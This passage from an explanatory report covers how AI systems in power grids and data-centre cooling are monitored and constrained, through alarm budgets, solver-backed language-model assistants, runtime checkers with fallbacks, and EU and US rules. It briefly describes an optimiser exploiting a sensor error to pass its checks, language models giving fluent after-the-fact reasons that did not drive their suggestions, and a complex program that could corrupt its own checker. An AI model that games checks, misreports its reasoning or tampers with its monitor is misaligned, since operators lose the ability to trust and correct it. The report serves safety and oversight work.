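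Koster observed only two half-shifts and spoke with four of the operators. His thesis and the user evaluation are also both connected to the tool's developers through Jan Viebahn of TenneT, who led the evaluation and the paper on the tool and was Koster's mentor at the company. That connection gave both studies access to a control room that few outsiders can enter, but an independent team should run the test with bad plans.

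### Programs that have to warn before they fail

GridOptions keeps operators involved by having them compare plans every evening. Software could instead run the grid by itself and alert an operator when it predicts that it will fail. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that tested this idea. The competition was part of a series called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs, or "agents", try to keep a simulated grid running.

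Each agent had to operate part of a standard test grid for 24 separate weeks. It could rearrange substations, disconnect lines or change the output of power plants. About once a day, an opponent program disconnected a line for several hours. A week ended in failure if any customer lost power. Operating costs made up 70% of the score, and the agent's warnings made up the other 30%.

An agent warned the operator by raising an alarm for one of three areas of the grid. Each alarm used one point of an "attention budget", which regained 1.5 points a day up to a maximum of three. An agent with less than one point could not raise an alarm, so it could not simply raise them constantly. The ideal time for an alarm was 35 minutes before a failure. Alarms raised more than an hour or less than 10 minutes before a failure did not count, the latter because an operator would have no time to study the problem.

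An agent earned 100 points for a week without failure and lost 200 if it failed without a valid alarm. If it failed after a valid alarm *m* minutes ahead, it earned

100 × (1 − |35 − *m*| / 25) × *a*,

where *a* is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. The timing of the penalty therefore rewarded agents for recognising when they were in trouble, but surviving was always at least as good as predicting a failure.

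The winning agent kept the grid running for 16 of the 24 weeks and gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures. The runner-up also failed eight times and gave a valid alarm before four. The winner's other three alarms came only ten minutes before the failure. Late alarms often followed the loss of a high-voltage line, when the grid collapsed too quickly for the agent to give more notice. In one week, the runner-up instead raised an alarm 75 minutes before a failure and then had no budget left for another.

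The alarms were even less useful for finding the fault. The published scores match the formula only if its timing fraction is squared. For example, an alarm 40 minutes ahead scored 64 points, which is 100 × (1 − 0.2²) × 0.67. If the fraction is squared, only one of the winner's five valid alarms named the right area. An operator who trusted the others would have spent part of her 35 minutes looking in the wrong place.

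The winner raised an average of 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test. Only about one in 16 gave valid notice of a failure. Some of the others probably weren't mistakes, because they came before real trouble that the agent then resolved. But an operator would have seen nearly every alarm pass without a blackout, and might have stopped taking them seriously.

The failures of better agents were also harder to predict. Marot and colleagues gave the same simple alarm rule, which reacts to an overload after a line is lost, to two other agents. One never acted, and the rule gave a valid alarm before 14 of its 24 failures. The other searched for remedies by simulation, and the rule worked for only 10 of its 24 failures. When the researchers added a check of what would happen if further lines failed, the number of failures with a valid alarm rose to 21 for the first agent and 13 for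 the second. A capable agent solves the easy problems, so its remaining failures are less obvious than those of an agent that does nothing. A company therefore can't assume that a warning system developed for one version of its software will work as well for a better version.

The researchers concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough. More recent agents may be better at giving warnings, but no operator received the alarms in the competition, so it did not test how people would respond to them. The attention budget was only a model of what people can cope with. An operator who is out of practice might need more than 35 minutes.

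### Language models that call a solver

A language model could make other software easier to question, because an operator could ask for a calculation in ordinary words instead of searching through several screens. But language models make arithmetic errors and sometimes invent facts. Developers therefore usually use the model to choose a calculation and a conventional solver to run it.

*eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in the United States. The operator asks a question, and the language model suggests actions. A digital twin, a computer model of the real grid, simulates these actions and filters out the harmful ones. The operator can add complications, such as a failed communication link, before deciding. The laboratory also wanted the language model to help with rules, since the American reliability standards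 alone are 1,926 pages long.

In the report's only test, the model did a much simpler task, matching equipment names between two versions of a grid model, one for daily operation and one for long-term planning. It took minutes, compared with several weeks for staff. As a check, the researchers simulated an event in both versions and found similar results for the flow on one major route and the frequency at one location. Automating the matching could save engineers a lot of tedious work, but the test gives little indication of how good the model's advice would be during an emergency.

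Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built a more complete assistant for a model of the Greek transmission grid. It can use nine tools, for example to look up measurements or simulate the loss of a line. A question such as "What happens if line 12 fails at 18:00?" goes through these steps:

1. The language model selects the line-failure simulation and fills in the line and time.
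2. Ordinary software checks that the tool is on the approved list and that the request is valid.
3. The operator approves this particular simulation. (Most lookups do not need approval.)
4. A conventional solver calculates the power flows.
5. The software labels each result, so that F1 might stand for "highest line load, 104%, 18:00".
6. The model writes an answer that refers to F1, and the software inserts the number.

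If the model generates a number itself, the software withholds its answer and displays a standard summary of the results instead. Below each answer, the operator sees the values with their units and times, the tool that produced them and the exact request. If the model misinterpreted her question and simulated the wrong time, such as 08:00, she can spot the error even though the number is correct for that time.

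In 590 runs of the main model on 118 prepared tasks, the assistant completed 93.7% of the tasks. On ordinary questions, it selected the right tool and main inputs 96.5% of the time. The safeguards held in every run, and in a further 1,416 runs with four different models. When the researchers removed the safeguards, only 39.2% of the main model's answers had numbers that the calculations supported. The safeguards added at most 16 milliseconds per request. They make an answer easier to question because the operator can trace every figure.

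A traceable number can still be wrong. The Greek assistant uses real measurements of total demand but divides that total equally among the 20 loads in its grid model. If demand is 6,000 megawatts, each load gets 300, whether it represents a big city or a rural area. The solver then correctly calculates flows for a distribution of demand that the real grid does not have. The safeguards also cover only the numbers, not the words the language model writes around them. The model could describe a line load of 104% as "comfortably within limits", and an operator in a hurry might read that description and miss the number.

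Mylonas and colleagues compare their system with several earlier ones, which show how far this research has moved beyond simulation.

| Assistant | What the language model does | What it ran on |
|---|---|---|
| eGridGPT | Suggests actions for a digital twin to test | Matching names between two grid models |
| GridMind | Calls solvers for optimal power flow and failure analysis | Standard test grids |
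| X-GridAgent | Plans and coordinates several analyses | An artificial grid resembling Texas |
| PowerChain | Assembles analyses for local distribution grids | A set of distribution-grid tasks |
| Mylonas and colleagues' assistant | Selects tools and writes answers around their results | A Greek grid model with real measurements |

The Greek system comes closest to real operation, but its main test used prepared questions that software scored automatically. Only 87 of the 118 questions had different wording, and all 12 tasks that needed several steps used the same two tools in the same order. Operators have used GridOptions in their evening work, whereas the published evidence for these assistants comes from benchmarks and grid models. A sensible next step would be to let operators use an assistant that cannot act on its own alongside their normal tools, and record how often it misunderstood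 them and whether they noticed.

### Why a fluent reason may not be the real one

An operator who can talk to an assistant will naturally ask it why it suggested an action. A language model writes by repeatedly calculating which words are likely to come next, and it generates a reason in the same way, from the question and the conversation so far. It can do this without retrieving a record of the calculation that led to the suggestion, and it may have no access to one.

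Suppose a model suggests opening breaker 7 because that breaker appears often in the old logs in its training data. When the operator asks for a reason, the explanation it generates is that opening breaker 7 would relieve line A. This may be true, and a solver can confirm it, so the suggestion could be good even though the stated reason played no part in producing it. But the operator would be wrong to conclude that the model had compared the loads and would do so again tomorrow, when opening breaker 7 might overload another line.

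Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Because later words depend on earlier ones, these steps can influence the answer, while a justification written afterwards cannot. But most of the calculation happens inside the model and never appears as text, so the written steps can leave out something important. A company that reads them may find some problems, but finding none doesn't prove that the model reasoned well.

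*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations that people can test from accounts that merely rationalise a result. To test the claim about line A, engineers could remove the overload in a copy of the grid model and ask the decision-support model for a suggestion again. Because its answers may vary, they would need to do this many times, both with and without the overload. If it suggests breaker 7 in 18 of 20 runs with the overload and 17 of 20 without it, the overload evidently made little difference. If it suggests breaker 7 in only 2 of the 20 runs without the overload, the stated reason is much more believable, although removing an overload also changes other readings that might have influenced the suggestion.

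An operator with five minutes left to decide cannot test why a model suggested an action. During a shift, the operator should instead ask what the action would do, which a solver can calculate. Engineers can investigate the model's reasons later, using the log of its tool use. For example, they can count the logged simulations to test a claim that the model checked the loss of every power line.

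## Can an opaque controller be kept within limits people understand?

Operators who can't find out why a program chose an action can still require the action to stay within stated limits. In runtime assurance, a complex program proposes an action and a simple, well-understood checker tests it. If the action would break a limit, the checker blocks or replaces it, and a conventional fallback can take control. The complex program remains opaque, but people need to understand only the limits, the checker and the fallback.

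### Why a simple program can check a complex one

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses sorting as an example. Suppose a company has a fast sorting program that is too complex to prove correct, and a slow one that engineers have proved correct. It runs the fast program but lets it only reorder items, not add, change or delete them. A checker then reads through the result once. If an item is out of order, or the fast program has taken longer than it was supposed to, the slow program sorts the list instead. The company always gets a correctly sorted list, even if a person does the first sort instead of the fast program.

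The checker guarantees that the list is sorted correctly, but not that it was sorted as fast as possible. Similarly, a checker on the grid could guarantee that a plan overloads no line and still pass one that costs twice as much as necessary. The company has to monitor separately whether the complex program saves money.

A command to a machine is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right command. Sha proposes checking only whether the machine would still be stable afterwards. The checker rejects any command that might make the machine unstable and accepts the rest. The Boeing 777 has two flight controllers that work together in roughly this way. The normal one is sophisticated and specific to the aircraft. The second uses control rules from the Boeing 747, which airlines had relied on for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep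 the aircraft within the conditions that the older rules can handle.

### The parts and the switching rule

Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture, and Crenshaw (2008) credits a 2001 paper by Sha with describing it. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) gives its three parts:

- The high-performance controller proposes actions. It can be a neural network or anything else that works well but resists proof.
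- The high-assurance controller is the fallback. It keeps the system safe, possibly at a higher cost.
- The decision module tests each proposal and determines which controller is in charge.

The decision module accepts a proposal only if the fallback could still keep the system within its limits afterwards. Otherwise it switches to the fallback, and it switches back once the system is safe and stable.

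Sha requires engineers to verify that the complex program can't corrupt the checker or the fallback, that the fallback always runs in time, and that it works correctly despite the faults they expect. The complex program could, for example, corrupt a checker that shares its memory.

The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes Auto GCAS, which takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 it recovered an F-16 whose student pilot had passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, a manoeuvre pilots already knew from training.

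### Being within limits is not enough

A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but no brake can save it. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish states that are within limits from states that are also recoverable. If a car can brake at *a* metres per second squared and is *d* metres from the wall, its highest recoverable speed is

√(2 × *a* × *d*).

With *a* = 8 and *d* = 25, that is 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour.

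The checker must also allow for the time between checks. If it checks once a second, a car that passes the check at 20 metres per second will be only 5 metres from the wall at the next one. Even if the car does not speed up in that second, the highest safe speed is about 13.5 metres per second. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method of shrinking the recoverable region by a margin that depends on how fast the system can change and the time between checks.

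The overheating line in the earlier example has the same problem. If redispatch is the only fallback, the grid cannot be recovered after 14:40, although the line does not disconnect until 15:00. Adding switching as a second fallback would extend the recovery deadline to 14:55. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that use several fallbacks because relying on one forces the checker to be more conservative.

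Engineers can calculate the recoverable region in advance, which makes the check very fast. But for a system with many variables, the calculation may be impossible or cover only a small part of the region that is really safe. Alternatively, the checker can simulate the fallback for each proposed action, starting from the state that action would produce. This works better for complex and changing systems, but the forecast becomes less accurate the further ahead it goes. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof that the fallback is safe with checks during operation. In one of its case studies, neural networks occasionally issued unsafe commands to a group of F-16s, but the architecture prevented collisions.

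Switching back can also cause problems. If the complex program regains control as soon as the danger has passed, it may repeat the proposal that triggered the switch, and repeated switching wears out equipment. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground, while other systems wait for a person to hand control back. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes handing control back gradually by mixing the outputs of both controllers. This could work for a valve, which can be half open, but not for a circuit breaker, which has to be either open or closed.

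### A line with a limit of 1,000 megawatts

Suppose a program proposes two plans for the next hour, and a line can safely carry 1,000 megawatts. (The figures in this example are invented.) The checker tests both plans against the N-1 rule. Under the first plan, a single fault would push the flow on the line to 1,080 megawatts, so the checker rejects it. The second plan passes because the flow would reach at most 985 megawatts after any single fault.

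Grid companies already have tools that could serve as this checker. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic et al., 2021) lists the state estimator and real-time contingency analysis, which simulates faults, among the critical tools in control rooms. The calculation does not depend on how the program arrived at its plan, so an engineer could test a neural network's proposal in the same way as a colleague's.

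But the 985 megawatts is an estimate. If the true flow can be up to 5% higher, it could reach 985 × 1.05, or about 1,034 megawatts, and the checker may have approved an overload. To rule this out, the checker must accept only estimates of up to 1,000 / 1.05, or about 952 megawatts. The second plan then fails as well, and the program has to find another.

This margin restores part of the inefficiency that the complex program was meant to avoid. When the estimate is accurate, 48 megawatts of the line's capacity go unused. Suppose keeping one megawatt off the line costs €40 an hour in redispatch, and the limit restricts flow for 2,000 hours a year.

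| Largest error in the estimate | Highest estimate the checker accepts | Capacity left unused | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 MW | 0 MW | €0 |
| 2% | 980 MW | 20 MW | €1.6 million |
| 5% | 952 MW | 48 MW | €3.8 million |
| 10% | 909 MW | 91 MW | €7.3 million |

Better meters or a better grid model that cut the error from 5% to 2% would therefore be worth about €2.2 million a year on this one line. A company could gain more from improving the checker than from improving the program that makes the proposals. A checker that relied on the fast DC approximation and allowed for its worst error, about 25%, would accept only 800 megawatts, so the final check should use the AC method, as it does in GridOptions.

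Rejecting a bad plan can still leave the grid in danger. If the grid is within its limits, the checker can block the plan and leave everything as it is. But if a line is already overloaded, doing nothing is also dangerous, so the checker needs a fallback that relieves the line.

### How Google handed over its cooling

The servers in data centres need powerful cooling. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind developed a program that recommended settings for the cooling systems. Managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, and the systems used around 40% less energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). But the operators complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, much as Swissgrid's operators did before the Autopilot. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling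 and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google then gave the program direct control in several data centres.

Every five minutes, the program received readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how possible combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The program discarded low-confidence actions and checked the best of the rest against the operators' list of safety limits. It then sent its choice to the data centre, where the local control system checked it again against its own limits. Operators could end AI control at any time, and the site's conventional rules would take over smoothly. Those rules would also take over automatically if the program broke a safety limit.

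Google reported that the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months. The company had confined the program to a narrow range of settings and acknowledged that this reduced the savings. Google's 40% and 30% figures come from different periods and perhaps different data centres, so the gap between them does not show how much the limits reduced the savings. Both figures are also self-reported. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the 40% claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. The 30% figure compares the program with past performance, so other improvements to the buildings may have contributed.

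### Better tests of the same idea

Google and DeepMind later tested a similar algorithm in a fairer comparison, though not in data centres. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports three-month trials at a university campus and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and the conventional controller ran on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. The AI saved about 9% of the energy at the university and 13% at the other site. It saved less in hot weather and when demand was high, possibly because equipment near full capacity leaves little to optimise.

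The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. Limits on actions, such as the lowest temperature setting of a chiller, are easy to guarantee because the software never considers anything outside them. Limits on readings depend on what the equipment does next. Ten neural networks therefore predicted each reading for the next 15 minutes, and the software rejected an action unless

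average prediction + disagreement between the networks ≤ limit,

where the disagreement is the standard deviation of the ten predictions. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C) and the average prediction is 44.4°F. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the total is 44.9 and the action passes. If it is 0.8, the total is 45.2 and the action fails. This margin is cheaper than a fixed one because it shrinks when the predictions agree. But all ten networks learned from the same data, so they can also agree on the same wrong answer.

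This check is also less transparent than the one on the 1,000-megawatt line, because it relies on neural networks. The building's own control system provided a simpler backup, with its own safety checks and the ability to change an action before passing it on. If the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, the conventional controller took over automatically, and a person had to flip a switch to restore AI control.

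The AI kept within the limits on readings about as often as the conventional controller. Both broke some limits, partly because people had set certain ones too tightly. The facility managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left no permitted action. At other times, the researchers found that the conventional controller took sensible actions that the AI's limits prohibited. People may understand each limit and still not foresee how 83 of them will interact.

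More recent work has brought the idea back to data centres. Zhan (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reports savings of 14–21% in cooling energy in a working data centre, over 2,000 hours of experiments and without breaking any limits. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a system that first imitated existing control and then corrected its proposed actions before they took effect. It broke temperature limits far less often than a system that was only penalised for doing so during training. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes making such corrections by replacing a prohibited action with the closest permitted one. For example, if the AI's proposed air temperature is 27°C and the limit is 25°C, the temperature is set to 25°C.

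Strict limits can remove most of the benefit. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) used records from 2023 to estimate how much energy better settings would have saved. The total was 126.8 megawatt-hours, but it fell to 82.1 when the researchers capped the savings and to 13.4 when they counted only actions that passed a further review. At the paper's price of $60 per megawatt-hour, the last amount is worth about $800, which would not pay for the review. Nobody carried out these actions, so it is uncertain how much savings the cap and the review would remove in practice.

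### What can engineers prove about a neural network?

Formal verification could show before installation that a neural network will stay within its limits, which might make some checks during operation unnecessary. Such a proof covers every input in a stated range, not just the tested ones, and bounds how far the network could exceed a limit.

Finding a bound low enough to be useful is difficult. A neural network combines many intermediate numbers, and a fast verification method works out the range of each separately. Suppose the predicted flow on a line is 900 megawatts plus one intermediate number minus another, each of which can be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the two numbers are always equal, the prediction is always 900. A method that ignores this connection can prove only that the prediction lies between 800 and 1,000. Such overestimates of the range add up from layer to layer.

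More exact methods track the connections between units. In a common type of network, each unit either passes its number on or outputs zero, so fifty units can have 2⁵⁰ combinations of states, about a thousand trillion. Verification programs can rule out many of these at once, but a large network may still require too much computation.

Loose bounds help explain why Giraud and colleagues could guarantee so little about their neural networks on the largest test grid, which had 793 connection points. National grids are larger, so a company that bought such a neural network today should not expect a tight guarantee for its whole grid.

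Even a tight bound depends on several assumptions:

- The grid has the same lines and plants in service as the model in the proof. A proof for the intact grid does not cover the grid after a fault unless engineers included that case.
- The equations describe the real grid accurately enough.
- The inputs are correct and stay within the stated range.
- Nobody has changed the network since the proof.

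The last assumption is a problem for software that keeps learning. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day, so a proof from Monday would not have applied on Tuesday. A separate checker avoids this problem because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers need not verify it again when the complex controller changes.

Proofs and checkers can also support each other. A simple program could check whether the current demand and the lines in service still meet the proof's conditions, and switch to the fallback if they don't. Al-Refai and colleagues describe a safety standard that similarly requires designers to define a system's operating conditions, detect when it leaves them and trigger a safe fallback. However, they report that formal verification is only weakly integrated with monitoring during operation in power systems and the other fields they surveyed.

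### When the checker itself is wrong

A checker can apply the right limit to a wrong reading. During the trials by Luo and colleagues, a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor in the pipe that the chiller supplied. The limit of 45°F applied to the main sensor, so the AI learned to save energy by setting the chiller to 47°F. This was fine if the main sensor was accurate, but if it was reading 2°F too low, the water was really at 47°F while every check passed. An optimiser is especially likely to exploit such an error because it looks for the settings that appear to use the least energy.

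Sensors often fail without warning. Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026) report in *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* that many sensors in their projects failed silently and that others drifted out of calibration. Luo and colleagues found readings that were stuck, physically impossible or in different units from the limits. A checker can catch some of these faults with simple tests, such as whether each sensor is still sending data and whether its values are plausible. Auto GCAS won't start a manoeuvre if a system it relies on has failed, because a false navigation signal could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. On the grid, the checker would ideally use some meters that the program proposing the actions does not use.

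A hazard that nobody wrote down is harder to catch. Even known constraints can be missing from the software, as most of the German constraints on switching are. A checker that tested only line loads would approve an action that led to dangerously low voltage. The designers of Auto GCAS had to list situations when a rescue would itself do harm, such as during mid-air refuelling. They ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In 2025, automatic health checks at AWS also did harm by repeatedly removing working servers.

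Conditions also change after engineers set the limits. Chillers become less efficient as dirt builds up, then improve at once when someone cleans them. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, even the software that carried out the AI's commands changed several times. Zech and colleagues found that early experiments in a real university building went worse than in their simulations.

*LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulator for liquid cooling, recommends running an AI in "shadow mode" before giving it control. The AI makes decisions from live data, but the software only logs them and compares them with the existing controller's. Zech and colleagues argue that this does not work for heating and cooling, and they are right that a log can't show how the building would have responded to an action nobody took. But it can show how often the checker would have rejected the AI's proposals, whether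 the limits ever ruled out every option, and whether the checker failed when a sensor did. A company can learn this at little risk, then learn the rest by giving the AI control of one part of the system.

Too many false alarms are dangerous because people turn the checker off. One pilot predicted that a single unnecessary pull-up would make most pilots disable Auto GCAS. The designers therefore had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, they set the system to intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained. Pilots can also select a smaller safety margin for low flying. A grid company could also let operators choose between margins, as long as it recorded who reduced the margin and why.

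### A fallback that works on the day

Making a system more efficient can use up the resources a fallback needs. Suppose a fault would overload a line by 80 megawatts, but the line could withstand this long enough for redispatch to correct it. The fallback is to raise output at southern power plants by 80 megawatts and lower it in the north. If an optimiser has saved money by leaving only 50 megawatts of spare capacity in the south, the plants there can't raise output enough. The checker must therefore test that enough spare capacity is available and that the lines are within their limits.

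The fallback should also differ from the main system. In Britain's air traffic failure, the backup ran the same software and failed on the same flight plan. Sha's slow sorting program is a much better backup because it uses a different, simpler method. A fallback for a neural network that plans redispatch could be a conventional optimiser, or a short list of actions that engineers have already tested. The fallback also needs its own data source, or a stuck feed will give both systems outdated data.

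A human fallback depends on skills that fade without practice. Cassiadoro and colleagues found that control-room staff may go a whole career without performing certain critical tasks, yet must stay competent to do them. They also list the ability to take manual control among the features staff need before they will accept a new tool. But manual control is useful only if enough people on the shift can run the grid that way.

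Automatic fallbacks also need regular use. A conventional controller that has been idle for two years may contain settings for equipment that the company has since replaced. The trials by Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by running the conventional controller every second day, which also provided a baseline for measuring savings. Doing this permanently would lose a company half of its savings, but running the fallback one day a month would lose only about 3%. Managers could vary the day so that the fallback sometimes ran in hot weather or under heavy demand.

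## What do regulators and laws require people to be able to see?

An infrastructure company can choose whether to keep logs, give operators clear displays or test its fallback. The European Union's AI Act will make some of these safeguards compulsory for certain AI systems. In the United States, Britain and Australia, most guidance about AI in infrastructure is voluntary, though companies must follow older reliability and security rules that apply to any software.

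### Which software the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extensive requirements for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these systems. Its second point covers those intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

Companies were originally due to meet these duties from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It cites late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as the reasons.

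A system already in service by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, or by August 2030 if public authorities are meant to use it. Infrastructure companies often keep software for decades, so some AI systems could stay outside the rules well into the 2030s. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. For example, the cooling software that Luo and colleagues tested retrained its neural networks every day, but its design stayed much the same.

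The Act also applies only to AI, which it defines as software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. This excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. FirstEnergy's alarm program, the British flight plan processor and Amazon's DNS automation would probably not have counted as AI, even if the Act had otherwise applied to them. Air traffic control and flood barriers are also not listed in point 2 of Annex III.

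Deciding what counts as a safety component is harder. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page that accompanies its draft guidelines, gives examples.

| What the AI system does | High-risk? | The Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Measures pressure in the drinking water supply | Yes | It is a safety component |
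| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Finds anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | It only adds to the information behind a decision |
| Warns a grid control centre of an impending outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and the operator decides |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to harm |

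Operators would check an anomaly because it might affect the grid's stability, so the two anomaly detectors are difficult to tell apart. GridOptions, the Dutch tool that shows operators several switching plans, could be classified either way. It supports decisions about how power flows through the grid, but only adds to the operators' options.

The European Commission's reasoning about the outage warning is weak. A false warning would not cause an outage, as the Commission argues, but the greater danger is a warning that never comes. In Ohio in 2003, operators assumed nothing was wrong because their alarm system was silent. An operator who has relied on an AI warning system for several years could make the same mistake.

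The 2026 amendments may change some of these answers. Under the new definition, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only optimises performance or makes a service more efficient doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety, so calling a product an optimiser isn't enough to exempt it.

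Someone still has to work out what would happen if the software failed, which depends on the rest of the system. Mistakes by a program like the Swiss Autopilot mainly cost money as long as the secondary reserve can correct them. If the company cut that reserve, the program could become a safety component without any change to its code.

### What operators have to be able to see

The 2026 amendments left the Act's articles on logging, transparency and human oversight unchanged. Under Article 14, the provider, which is the company that develops the system or has it developed, must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

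- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Suppose that a high-risk program on the two-line grid proposes opening a breaker. The operator needs to know, for example, that the program checks line loads but not voltages, and she must be able to reject the proposal. The Act does not clearly entitle her to the reasons for it. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the infrastructure company to interpret the output and use it properly. An opaque neural network could probably meet that requirement if its limits were clear and its proposals easy to read. This standard is reasonable because the evidence that displays of status and limits help operators is stronger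 than the evidence that detailed reasons do.

Stopping the program safely could be harder than explaining it. If the two lines carry more power than the N-1 rule would allow without the program, the stop procedure has to reduce the flow first, and the operator has to know how long that takes.

Under Article 26, the infrastructure company must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI became weaker in 2026. According to the European Union, companies must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

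In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries, including the United States, published joint guidance that is stricter about automatic control. It advises companies to limit AI's active control of physical equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes how equipment is controlled, the guidance recommends points at which a person has to step in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees. The guidance is voluntary and, by its own terms, does not override existing law.

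The guidance is most definite about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can make up plausible but false information. This doesn't rule out language-model assistants that leave the decision to an operator, like the Greek research assistant. But if an operator under time pressure accepts whatever the assistant writes, the language model is in effect making the decision.

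CISA and its partners are less sure about explanations. They suggest that operators ask for AI outputs to come with clear documentation of how the system reached them, but later acknowledge that it is an open question whether explanation tools, which mainly help developers understand their models, are adequate for operational technology. Companies can account for both points by using explanations where they help but never letting safety depend on them.

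NERC similarly says in a non-binding white paper on AI in control rooms that operators should have the final input. Taken literally, this would rule out a program like the Swiss Autopilot. The AI Act would allow such a program because it requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, but not that they approve each action.

TOP-010-1(i), one of NERC's mandatory standards, may do more for operators than NERC's white paper. It requires transmission companies to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm program fails. FirstEnergy had no such monitor in 2003. Companies must also show operators the quality of their real-time data. The standard applies to what the software does, however it works, so a company that replaced a conventional alarm program with machine learning would still have to comply.

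### What vendors have to tell infrastructure companies

A company can't pass on information that its vendor withholds. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so a company might not even know that it has bought any. CISA and its partners advise companies to settle the following in the contract:

- which AI features the product contains and what they do
- which software components it is made of, and where any AI models run
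- whether the vendor may train its models on the company's data
- whether the product works without a constant internet connection
- when the company can turn the AI features off.

They also want vendors to notify customers if they find that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Vendors already have procedures for announcing security flaws, but bad advice may not involve one. Suppose ten grid companies use the same tool, and one discovers that it recommends dangerous switching during ice storms. Without a duty to notify, the other nine might not find out until the next storm.

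The guidance also advises companies to compare a system's false alarms with how often real problems occur. In a hypothetical example, a vendor accurately reports that its tool catches 90% of failing machines and raises false alarms for 1% of healthy ones. If 10 of a company's 10,000 machines are about to fail, the tool raises 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. If 500 machines are about to fail, it raises 450 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about 83% are real. A company that knows only the vendor's two percentages can't tell whether so many alarms will be false that its staff start to ignore the tool.

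The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures, and explain how to collect its logs. If the provider uses someone else's AI model or components, the provider and the supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from this requirement unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

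A company can become the provider of a high-risk system by giving existing software a new purpose. This happens, for example, if a grid company buys a forecasting program meant for energy traders and uses it to decide which districts to disconnect in an emergency. Under the European Union's amendments, the original vendor must then give the grid company technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

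One sentence in a standard contract might be enough for that. Vendors have good reason to include it, because the amendments also let authorities fine those who fail to cooperate. An infrastructure company should therefore settle this before buying the software, while it can still choose another vendor.

A company that develops its own software has a different problem because it is both the provider and the user. If GridOptions counted as high-risk, TenneT would have to write the instructions and then follow them. Its developers would probably know their tool better than most vendors know theirs, but there would be no outside customer to ask them difficult questions about it.

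### What regulators receive

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Infrastructure companies must keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months.

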